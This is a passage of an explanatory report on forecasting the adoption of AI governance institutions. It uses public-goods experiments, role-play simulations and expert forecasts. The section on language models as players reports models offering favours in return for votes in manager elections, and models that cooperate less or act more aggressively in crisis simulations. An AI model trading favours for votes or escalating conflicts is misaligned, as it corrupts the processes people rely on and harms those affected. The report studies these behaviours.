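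In the first round, 36.9% of participants chose the sanctioning institution. They earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 for the others, largely because they punished one another so much. By the last round, 92.9% were in the sanctioning institution and contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average, while the few who remained outside contributed nothing.

The change began with the about 13% of participants who, in the first round, joined the sanctioning institution, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished those who gave little. From the fifth round, high contributors in the sanctioning institution earned more than free-riders outside it, and participants moved to where earnings were higher. Most newcomers began punishing as soon as they joined, even though they would have earned slightly more by leaving it to others. Once nearly everyone contributed, few people needed punishing,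 so enforcement cost very little.

Members of the sanctioning institution earned about 6 tokens a round less than outsiders before the fifth round, and about 6 more afterwards. On those averages, someone who joined at the start and stayed would have broken even with outsiders around the tenth round. This matters for forecasting because, if a round represents a year of running a treaty, most governments would leave office before recovering the early losses.

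Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment in 2019–21 with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. They used the original software and instructions, translated where necessary. The last column of the table shows how much more the sanctioning institution's members earned than non-members in the final round.

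| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Extra tokens earned, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 37% | 93% | 9.5 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 8.9 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 8.5 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 7.8 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 6.2 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 4.5 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 4.4 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 1.3 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the success criteria that the researchers had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not, because the extra earnings there were too small to distinguish from chance. In Oxford, too few people also chose sanctions.

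In the replication across seven laboratories, 58% of participants chose the sanctioning institution in the first round and 85% in the last. This fits only part of how people often summarise the 2006 result, which is that participants avoid sanctions at first and accept them after experience. Acceptance did grow with experience, but most participants chose sanctions from the start. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that support will grow if members visibly do better than outsiders, but much less confident that it will start low.

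Oxford, where membership paid least, also had the smallest share of members at the end. Seven laboratories are too few to establish a pattern, and Valencia fits it poorly, but the comparison suggests that experience with an institution increases support for it mainly when the experience is good. Participants could easily compare the two institutions because they saw the average earnings in both after every round. A government deciding whether to join an AI inspection regime can't see what would have happened without it.

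People can also learn from others' experience. In a later experiment, Gürerk told participants how a previous group had fared. These participants were less reluctant to join a punishing institution, punished less, and reached full cooperation sooner than participants who hadn't been told. This gives some reason to expect an AI institution to spread after one country has tried it successfully. But governments copied the first AI safety institutes within months, before anyone could have known how well they worked, so copying doesn't always depend on evidence of success.

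### Forming an institution by consent

Participants in these experiments could join the sanctioning institution without anyone's permission, and outsiders received nothing from its pot. Treaties differ in both respects, because the parties have to agree and a country that stays out may still benefit if the others make AI safer.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied this harder case with groups of four over 20 rounds. Each round had three stages:

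1. Each player announced whether they were willing to join an organisation that would punish any member who contributed less than everything.
2. The willing players learned how many others were willing, then voted on whether to create the organisation. It came into existence only if all of them agreed, and they shared its cost.
3. Everyone decided how much to contribute. The organisation could not punish non-members, but they received an equal share of the benefits.

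In an invented example, each of four players has 20 tokens, every contributed token pays 0.4 to each player, and the organisation costs 2 to run. If *s* players join and contribute all their tokens, each member gets 0.4 × 20 × *s* − 2/*s*. Each outsider keeps 20 tokens and gets the same 0.4 × 20 × *s* without sharing the cost.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
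| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Players who cared only about their own earnings would form an organisation of three. Its members would earn less than the outsider, but they would earn 23.3 rather than the 20 they would get without an organisation. None of them could gain by leaving, because the remaining two would then refuse to go ahead with it.

The participants behaved differently. By the final rounds, between 70% and 100% of groups had an organisation, depending on the version of the game, and about three-quarters of those organisations included all four players. Kosfeld and colleagues found that people were very reluctant to create an organisation that left someone free to benefit at their expense, even when they would have earned more with it. They attribute this reluctance to a dislike of unequal outcomes. It may also have been a bargaining tactic, since refusing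 to create the organisation in one round could persuade the holdout to join in the next.

If governments felt the same way, the acceptance condition would therefore overestimate how likely they are to accept an incomplete agreement. Suppose the United States and its allies would each be slightly better off under a joint limit on AI training, while China stayed out and gained much more. This case meets the condition, but the experiment suggests that some members would refuse.

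Penalties for outsiders could change this. In the example, an outsider gets 44 and would get 31.5 by joining, so any penalty above 12.5 makes joining the better choice. Belfield proposes such a penalty, which would deny advanced chips to countries outside an agreement. The experiment had no penalty for outsiders, so its results apply better to a shared pause or a voluntary limit than to an agreement like Belfield's.

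### Voting for rewards or punishment

Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, let groups decide whether to add rewards or punishments to a public goods game. Groups typically voted for rewards, although punishment sustained cooperation better.

Gürerk's other experiments suggest that this preference may fade. When he let team leaders choose between rewards and punishments, almost all began with rewards, but most had switched to punishments by the end. Participants who could join an institution that used rewards cooperated fairly well at first and then gradually stopped. Members tended to reward people who were already contributing, which did little to change the behaviour of those who weren't. Rewards also have to continue for as long as people cooperate, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone complies.

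The White House accord, which has no penalties, is consistent with these votes. But in 2025 California enacted SB 53, which imposes fines, and did not enact SB 813, which would have given certified developers legal protection. This is only one bill of each kind, but there is a good reason for the difference. Participants in the experiments voted on punishments they might suffer themselves, while legislators vote on punishments for companies. The preference for rewards should therefore be more useful for forecasting treaties and industry agreements than statutes.

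Sutter and colleagues also found that people cooperated more under rules they had chosen than under the same rules imposed by the experimenter. Kingsley and Brown found no such benefit in 2016. The effect concerns how well an institution works after adoption, so it would help predict adoption only if governments knew about it and let it influence their choice.

In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (2014), Markussen, Putterman and Tyran offered groups a choice between a costly formal scheme with automatic fines, informal punishment by other members, and no sanctions. Participants chose informal punishment surprisingly often, and considered the formal scheme's cost when they voted. For AI, this suggests that public criticism and pressure between companies may be chosen over an expensive inspectorate, even when the inspectorate would be worth its cost.

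### Climate thresholds and the choice of treaty

In these games, players lose a little whenever someone defects, whereas a developer that trains a sufficiently dangerous AI model might cause a catastrophe all at once. Experiments on climate change come closer to modelling this risk. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg asked groups of ten to contribute enough to avoid crossing a threshold beyond which everyone would suffer a large loss. Most groups succeeded when they knew where the threshold was, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it lay within a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

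Uncertainty about the threshold's location weakens the incentive to contribute. Suppose crossing the threshold costs each player 15, and the group needs exactly 150 contributions to avoid this. If the others have given 149, the last contribution saves its giver 15. But if the required number is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200, each additional contribution in that range reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the giver. Anyone who has to pay 1 for that contribution will stop contributing.

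Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe, and many people doubt that such a threshold exists, whereas the participants in the experiment at least agreed on the odds. Agreement on where the danger begins may therefore do more to bring about a binding limit than greater fear of AI. A forecaster could reasonably raise the probability of such a limit if American and Chinese scientists endorsed the same test for a dangerous model.

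Barrett and Dannenberg later studied treaty design more directly in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), where groups chose between two games. The first was an ordinary dilemma, which offered the highest possible payoff if everyone cooperated, but each player was always tempted to defect. The second had a lower maximum payoff, but once enough players contributed, it was in everyone else's interest to contribute too. A treaty that bans trade in certain products with outsiders resembles the second game, because staying out becomes more expensive as more countries join.

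Groups did better when they chose the second game, yet many of them repeatedly chose the first. Repetition did not reliably correct this mistake, whereas participants in Gürerk's experiments moved towards sanctions. One explanation is that Gürerk's participants could watch another institution succeed while they decided. A group that kept choosing the first, more ambitious game never saw the results of the second. Negotiators of AI treaties are in much the same position, since they are unlikely to observe two rival treaties in operation at the same time.

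### How well the experiments match AI governance

AI governance differs from these experiments in the number of players who can punish. In Gürerk's game, if punishers split the cost of deterring one defector equally, each pays about 0.5 tokens in a group of 12, 0.9 in a group of seven and 1.6 in a group of three. Only a few governments could seriously penalize a country that broke an AI agreement, so each would have to bear a large share of the burden.

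The players are also unequal. Suppose one of the seven players starts with 80 tokens and the others with 20 each. Full contribution gives everyone 45.7, so the six small players gain 25.7 each and the large one loses 34.3. The large player would refuse even if punishment worked perfectly. The others could win its consent by paying it 5.7 tokens each, and they would still have 40, twice what they started with. But they would have to negotiate these side payments, and Gürerk's game has no stage for that.

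Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues studied players with unequal wealth in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011). Unequal groups were less likely to avoid the disaster, although announcing pledges to one another helped. The participants couldn't choose an institution, so the experiment is better evidence of whether unequal players will cooperate than of which rules they would adopt.

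Gürerk and his colleagues also prevented retaliation by shuffling the list of players after each round, so that participants who lost tokens couldn't tell who had punished them. By contrast, a country would know if the United States had cut off its chip supply. Fear of retaliation should make governments less willing to punish than the participants were, and therefore less likely to agree to a treaty that requires them to punish violators.

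Participants also had 30 rounds to learn, and the worst outcome was a smaller payment. Governments can learn from repeated small incidents, but they may not get another chance after a catastrophe. The evidence that support grows with experience is most relevant to institutions that run often and on a small scale, such as incident reporting or company audits. It is of little use for forecasting whether governments will adopt a joint AGI project, because they would have to decide before seeing one work.

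Finally, negotiators differ from students playing for themselves because they answer to ministers, legislatures and voters, and their experience of diplomacy may matter too. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues tested 102 policy and business leaders in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), using an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The leaders were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and those with more experience tended to demand more. Their behaviour is a reason to take the refusals in Kosfeld's experiment seriously, although they were not choosing institutions. Officials might be even less willing than students to accept a deal they considered unfair.

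Laboratory experiments can study many of these differences. An experiment on AI could give two players most of the tokens, let the others control a resource that those two need, allow retaliation, and end the game permanently if a disaster occurred. If participants still formed a sanctioning institution, that would be much better evidence about AI than existing studies with equal players.

Even a better experiment would restrict participants to the rules its designers had thought of. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) avoided this by having participants write their own rules, which could not remove the basic incentive to free-ride. Writing rules is a more realistic task for studying new institutions, but it makes the results harder to compare between groups.

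Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment increases cooperation in the laboratory, but argues that ethnographic and historical evidence does not show that it does so in the field. Communities that manage shared resources typically rely on methods that take little effort and on the prospect of dealing with the same people again. If he is right, the experiments exaggerate how often people will choose an institution that requires them to pay to punish others. A public register of safety incidents would then be more likely to be adopted than a treaty whose members must impose trade sanctions at their own expense.

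### Language models choosing institutions

Researchers have also run these experiments with language models in place of people. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages of doing so, including lower cost, easier repetition and fewer ethical problems.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 2006 game for language models. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds with the original payoffs.

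| Model | Choices for the sanctioning institution | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
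| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 100.0% | 11.1 | 0.71 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than other models. The average contributions support this. The choices of institution are less consistent. For example, o3-mini's figure rose from 43% to 100% and then fell to 70% as its reasoning effort increased. They ran most models five times, but o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

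All of these models are now old. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, again mostly with models that their developers had already replaced, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. Groups of five played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In some versions a manager could punish and reward the others, and in some of those the models elected the manager every five rounds. The models could choose who held the office but not whether it existed, so the study is more about behaviour inside an institution than the choice of one.

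Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. However, the models could send messages only in the version with a manager. In another experiment, messages alone raised Grok's figure from 4.5% to 95%, so the manager may have had very little effect. Groups of different models provide a fairer comparison because they could communicate with or without a manager. Removing the manager reduced cooperation by 9 to 20 percentage points in every mix that included Alibaba's Qwen, the least cooperative model.

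Groups made up of a single model never replaced their first elected manager, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48 elections. When the manager received a salary of five tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o offered private deals, such as favours in return for votes. Without the salary, only Claude and Qwen did so.

### Models as stand-ins for negotiators

A forecaster might ask language models to play the negotiators of a treaty, either in a game like this or in a role-play exercise. This works only if the models choose as people would. The 2025 results are a useful test of that, because we know how people answered the same question.

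The language models disagree with one another far more than groups of people do. In the European replication, the share choosing sanctions in the last round ranged from 64% to 97% among groups of people and from 28% to 100% among the models. Before seeing the human results, a researcher would have had no good reason to prefer Llama to o1-mini, yet the two would have led to opposite conclusions.

The models that appear to match people also reached their results differently. Llama chose the sanctioning institution in 99.6% of its decisions, or all but about two of 525. It therefore favored that institution from the start about as strongly as the human participants did by the end, so its choices can't show whether or how quickly people change their minds. The participants in 2006 used about 1.7 punishments for every reward, whereas every model used more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o hardly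 punished at all.

Some of the agreement may come from memory. The 2006 paper is well known, and the models' instructions used its terms "Sanctioning Institution" and "Sanction-Free Institution". A model that had learned the paper's result in training could repeat it and still be no use for a new question. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested Llama and o1-mini with a different story and different payoffs, and both models behaved much as before. This makes it less likely that the wording alone produced the results, but it doesn't rule out memory.

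Other experiments show similar problems. Lu and colleagues cite one in which a language model cooperated 65.4% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues ran the same games in English and Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model (*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, 2025). In Seyedin and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although both used single-model groups with no manager and no messages. They published no estimates of random variation, but the 40-point gap between these apparently identical conditions is larger than many of the effects they report.

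Averaging across models might help, as averaging across experts did for the Paris agreement. The nine rows in the table average 71%, between the 58% of people who chose sanctions in the first round of the replication and the 85% who chose them in the last. But the average depends on which models the researchers included, and replacing o1-mini with a second version of Llama would have moved it by about eight points.

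Newer models may be better substitutes for human participants. Researchers could test this by choosing a model and its instructions in advance, having it predict the results of unpublished human experiments, and comparing its errors with those of a simple guess. Passing would show only that the model can imitate the participants, who are mostly students. It would need a separate test on real negotiations before anyone relied on it to imitate a government.

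### Models as parties to institutions

Companies and governments may also let AI agents negotiate contracts, monitor compliance or decide whom to penalise. Differences between models are then no longer errors, because the forecaster wants to know how the models themselves will behave. If one company's agents accept sanctions and another's avoid them, a shared set of rules could spread among the first company's customers but fail among the second's.

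This matters more for emergence than for formal adoption. Treaties and statutes need the consent of people, and language models cannot vote on them. But a practice could become standard because millions of agents follow it in dealing with one another. Forecasting this would require experiments in which different companies' models choose their rules together. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used only groups of identical models, and the mixed groups in the 2026 study could not choose whether to have a manager.

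Models can behave very differently in mixed groups than among copies of themselves. Qwen contributed nothing when it played with its own copies, but contributed in every round when it played under an elected manager with four models that were more cooperative. A forecaster who had seen only the single-model groups would have expected much less cooperation.

The instructions given to the models also matter. Seyedin and colleagues told the models to maximise their own earnings, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no explicit goal. A company that deploys an agent will choose its goal and can change it quickly, so forecasting what AI agents will do partly depends on forecasting what their owners will tell them to do. Any result also needs an expiry date, since a company can replace the model in less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty.

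## Role-play and policy simulations

Laboratory experiments show a forecaster how people behave in a simplified problem, without the names, history and politics that a role-play includes. In a simulated interaction, people act out the parties to a particular dispute until they reach a decision, which the forecaster uses to predict the real one. Researchers have tested this method against known outcomes, though not on AI. Exercises about AI have mostly served purposes other than forecasting.

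### How a simulated interaction works

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, sets out a procedure, and Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used much the same one:

1. Someone neutral but well informed writes a description of the dispute, ideally about a page long. It covers the parties, their goals, their past dealings and the issue to be decided.
2. The forecaster lists the possible decisions, or leaves the list open if they aren't obvious.
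3. Each player reads a role first and the description second. The order matters because people interpret the same facts differently once they know which side they are on.
4. The players on each side confer, then meet their opponents. They can improvise, but they have to stay in role.
5. They continue until they agree or run out of time. Each player then writes down the decision separately. If there was none, they write down what they think would have happened.
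6. New groups repeat the exercise. The share of groups that reach each decision is its forecast probability, so four strikes in five sessions means an 80% chance of a strike.

The players in Green's simulation of a nurses' pay dispute were two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. If the two sides hadn't settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, as employment law then required. Eighteen of the 22 groups (82%) chose the settlement that the real parties had reached.

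Armstrong suggests about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another. To see why a second description is useful, suppose 20 groups play American and Chinese negotiators. Briefing A focuses on chip export controls, and briefing B focuses on the Hugging Face attack.

| Decision | Groups with briefing A | Groups with briefing B | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 7 | 2 | 45% |
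| Joint political statement | 2 | 4 | 30% |
| Incident reporting with agreed triggers | 1 | 3 | 20% |
| Binding treaty with inspections | 0 | 1 | 5% |

The 45% chance of no agreement is an average of 70% under one briefing and 20% under the other, so the forecast depends heavily on which briefing better matches what the real negotiators have in mind. A forecaster who used only one briefing would not have discovered this dependence.

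The players also only signed their treaty, and the Senate would still have to approve it. If the Senate would approve half of such treaties, the forecast for adoption falls from 5% to 2.5%.

### Green's tests on eight conflicts

In a 2002 study, Green tested whether role-play predicted decisions better than game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically. He emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts based on descriptions of conflicts. Some students read the same descriptions and predicted the decisions using their own judgement, while others acted out the conflicts.

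Green later added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports the combined results for all eight conflicts. The 102 forecasts by 23 game theorists were 31% accurate, the 357 by students using their judgement were 32% accurate, and the 105 from simulated interaction were 62% accurate. The table uses the journal version, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), which counts 101 forecasts by game theorists and 354 by students.

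| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
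| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Simulated interaction did best on every conflict. The decision most groups reached was correct in seven of the eight, compared with three for the game theorists' most common prediction. If we treat each share in the table as the probability given to the actual decision, the average squared error is 0.18 for simulated interaction, 0.53 for game theorists and 0.52 for guessing.

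Few people would have predicted this ranking. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulated interaction.

Armstrong's explanation is that each side's next move depends on the other's last one, and nobody can follow such a chain very far in their head. Two results support him. In his earlier research, 48 pairs of people read the role descriptions and discussed the conflict from the parties' point of view, but didn't act it out. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) also found that thinking about the roles did not improve accuracy, whereas groups who acted them out were right 60% of the time across nine conflicts. The people who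 only thought about the roles included 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the study counts as experts.

In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, 106 forecasts by experts were little more accurate than 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts did better when they used structured analogies, but still not as well as the role-players.

### Criticisms of the tests

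Five of the eight conflicts behind the 2005 result were also used for the 2002 result, so only the three new ones provide an independent retest. On those three, simulated interaction was right 63% of the time and the game theorists 39%. That is encouraging, but if the two methods were equally good, simulated interaction would still beat the game theorists on all three conflicts one time in eight. The chance of it doing so on all eight conflicts would be one in 256.

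The role-play results for three of the conflicts (the artists, the football players and the supermarket appliances) came from Armstrong's research in the 1980s, so they helped to suggest the hypothesis that Green was testing. Without these three, simulated interaction averages 66% accuracy, compared with 43% for students' judgement and 38% for game theorists. Its lead over students' judgement falls from 31 points to 23.

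Those three conflicts are also unusual because students using their judgement were right only 11% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Something must have misled the students for them to do that much worse than chance, which suggests that the outcomes were surprising. Armstrong warned in 2001 that researchers may pick past conflicts because they are interesting, which would make expert opinion look worse than it is.

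Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, checked for this bias in Green's first study by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones. Compared with unaided judgement, role-play reduced errors by 48% on the three easiest conflicts and 50% on the three hardest. Role-play therefore seems to work on unsurprising cases too, although six conflicts are too few to settle the matter.

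Green's first study also included a sixth conflict, in which a drug company's board decided how to respond when regulators recommended withdrawing one of its products. The game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. Green, following Armstrong, left this conflict out in 2005 because the regulators weren't represented, so there was no interaction to simulate. The reason is sound, and Armstrong had already written that role-play should work best when parties interact. But this was the only conflict in which the game theorists were more accurate, and including it would make the averages 37% for game theorists and 63% for role-play.

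The lists of possible decisions are a more serious problem for anyone forecasting institutions, because a forecaster has to write the list without knowing the outcome. Participants chose from three to six options, one of which was always what had happened or close to it, and for six of the eight conflicts the researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over.

Green asked five people to rate in hindsight, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. In three conflicts, most of them thought that no option fully matched the outcome. Simulated interaction still averaged 6.6, compared with 4.3 for game theorists and 4.1 for options chosen at random.

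Participants might also have recognised the cases, since all of them were real. The researchers disguised the names and asked people whether they knew the conflict. One game theorist recognised the artists' protest, and Green excluded his forecast. One role-player recognised the steel company but couldn't remember what it had decided. This seems a weak objection to the results, because recognition, or an accidental hint in the description, should also have helped the people using their judgement.

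A fairer criticism is that Green tested game theorists rather than game theory. There was no sign that any of them had built a formal model, so the result is weak evidence about the bargaining models that forecasters run on computers. In the first study, they spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. But those who took longer were no more accurate, and neither were those with more experience.

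Finally, advocates of role-play ran the tests. Armstrong had been promoting the method for years, supplied much of the data, and told Green in advance that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if he reasonably answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong then published a favourable assessment of the paper. He replies that the design favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, had no time limit and knew that Green would publish their names. Many of the role-players, by contrast, were students who happened to be in class. Green (2002) likewise concluded in *Embroiled in a conflict* that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his findings.

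Despite these replies, the organisers may have influenced the sessions without meaning to. Armstrong asked for a replication by someone who expected game theory to do better. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of the methods except his own and Armstrong's, and the two of them also wrote the 2011 study. Forecasts published before the outcome would be the best protection, and Armstrong describes one. In July 1982 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed his prediction that the football players would strike, and they did.

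### Would it work for AI institutions?

Only one of the eight conflicts, the water dispute, was between governments. Role-players did very well on it, but the question was whether two countries would go to war or one would release more water, and nobody had to design a lasting institution.

How well role-play forecasts a decision probably depends more on the number of parties than on the subject. Armstrong expects it to help most when two parties interact. His example of its limits is the mock convention that students at Washington and Lee University have held since 1908 to predict a party's presidential candidate, with delegates for all the states. The conventions were right 13 times out of 18 up to 1984. From 1936, when opinion polls became available, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times out of 12. Role-play is therefore more likely to help forecast the adoption of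 an American–Chinese incident channel than of a convention with 50 signatories, where counting national positions may work as well.

One of Armstrong's cases counts against another worry, that students will agree too easily because they want to finish and have no voters to answer to. He and a fellow editor were negotiating a new contract with their journal's publisher, and he was confident of a deal, but they didn't reach one. In later role-plays of this dispute over royalties, 42% of sessions ended without agreement, while only 12% of the people who used their judgement predicted no agreement. But the failed sessions took at most 80 minutes, whereas governments can leave an AI proposal undecided for years, which a role-play with a time limit can't represent well.

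The choice of role-players seems to matter less than one would expect. In the steel company simulation, Green gave the leading parts in eight groups to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of these eight groups reached the right decision, compared with five of the nine groups with random casting. Armstrong advises finding players similar to the real people if this is cheap. For AI simulations, former officials would be worth some extra cost because experienced leaders reject low offers more often than students do.

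### Exercises about AI governance

*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described an early version in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), after more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. They intended it to train people who work on AI and to explore possible futures.

A later paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Players often created international agreements, but these often proved fragile. This is the most relevant finding for forecasters because it suggests that they need to predict adoption and survival separately. However, it is based on the facilitators' impressions of what recurred. To use it as a forecast, one would need to know how many of the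 43 games produced an agreement, what kinds of agreement they were, and how many lasted.

RAND has run exercises on AGI crises, called *Infinite Potential*, in which participants play senior American officials advising the president. The players are all on the same side, as in Green's drug company board, so the exercise may show what the United States would propose but can't show whether China would accept.

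The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. The scenario describes one course of events in detail, with two endings, so readers can't tell how often the exercises went differently.

None of these exercises gives a probability for each institution that could later be scored, because they were designed for other purposes, such as training officials. Trainers want a dramatic crisis, a facilitator who keeps the story moving and players who try unusual ideas, all of which make the results less representative. If every game starts with a catastrophe, for example, the results apply only to worlds in which one has happened. Suppose 60% of such games end in a binding agreement, compared with 10% of games without a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe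 before the deadline is 20%. The forecast should then be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%.

### Turning an exercise into a forecast

The organisers would first have to fix a list of possible outcomes, including "no new institution" and "something else", and a rule for deciding which one a game has produced. People who don't know the purpose of the study should classify the outcomes.

Forecasters would need many independent runs to estimate how often groups create a given institution. If six of ten groups create an inspectorate, the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from about 31% to 83%. With 24 of 40 groups, it narrows to between 45% and 74%. Forty games with the same players would provide much less information than forty with new ones, because people remember what worked last time. A facilitator who improvises can also make supposedly separate games alike.

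If one of four options never occurs in ten runs, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 1 in 14, or 7%.

The organisers should also publish the briefing, the list and the resulting probabilities before the real decision. Otherwise they can run several versions and count only the one that came true. None of this needs a large budget. Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts of one conflict would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of them spent writing the description. Simulating an AI negotiation would need more research, but in the weeks after the September summit a forecaster could plausibly have simulated the US–China session planned for November 2026.

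Running a simulation more times reduces only random error. If students systematically underestimate how much a president dislikes binding treaties, using 400 groups will not correct the mistake.

### Language models as role-players

Language models can play every part in a simulation, which makes it practical to run hundreds of them. The closest comparison with human players is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), which used a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts chose how to respond, and language models simulated the same discussions. The experts' and models' choices were broadly similar, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

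The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This is worrying for a method that depends on participants taking their roles seriously. If a model plays a Chinese negotiator the same way as an American one, the simulation loses the clash of interests it was meant to reproduce.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may follow a role better. But the experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which models chose or worked under sanctioning institutions give little reassurance. Different models gave very different answers to a question that groups of people answered fairly consistently. Those experiments are only indirect evidence about role-play because they had no national roles or diplomatic history.

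Green's eight conflicts would be a poor test of language models, because his descriptions and results have been on the internet for two decades and a model may recognise a disguised case that no student would. Researchers would do better to use unresolved disputes, such as pay negotiations and takeover bids, which reach a decision within months and are common enough to provide a decent sample. They could run each one with students and with several models, and publish both sets of probabilities before the outcome is known. If the models' Brier scores matched the students' over 50 or so disputes, a forecaster would have some reason to use the models on an AI treaty.

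## Expert forecasts, forecasting crowds and prediction markets

Asking well-informed people how likely an institution is to be adopted, or looking up a published probability, is quicker than preparing a good role-play, which takes days. Forecasting websites have hosted questions about AI laws since at least 2021, and enough of these have resolved to check some of the forecasts.

### From judgements to a probability

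The simplest forecast is one expert's stated probability. In early September 2025 Dean Ball, who had recently left his job as a White House AI adviser, was "roughly 75%" confident that Governor Gavin Newsom would sign California's SB 53 by the end of the month, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, as the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) announced. That gives Ball a Brier score of 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale used for all scores below. But Newsom had until 15 October to sign, and if he had signed on 1 October, Ball would have scored 0.56 despite being right that he would sign.

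In a Delphi study, several experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own in later rounds. The answers are usually anonymous, so that one eminent person can't easily sway the rest. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round study from early 2025, in which 24 American experts assessed 11 types of measure against catastrophic AI risk. They found voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

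The voluntary White House accord of 2026 fits these views. However, "promising" covered both a measure's desirability and its feasibility, and a forecaster can't compute a Brier score from "unlikely" because it isn't a numerical probability. The experts had become more sceptical about feasibility by the last round, perhaps because they learned from one another or because they drifted towards the majority.

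Forecasting platforms combine forecasts from many people, typically by taking a median or by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. Some then push the result away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. One formula turns an average *p* into *p*ᵃ ÷ (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. Extremising makes sense if ten people have each reached 70% from different evidence, because their combined evidence should justify more confidence than any one person's. But if all ten based their forecasts on the same article about a governor's intentions, extremising makes the result overconfident.

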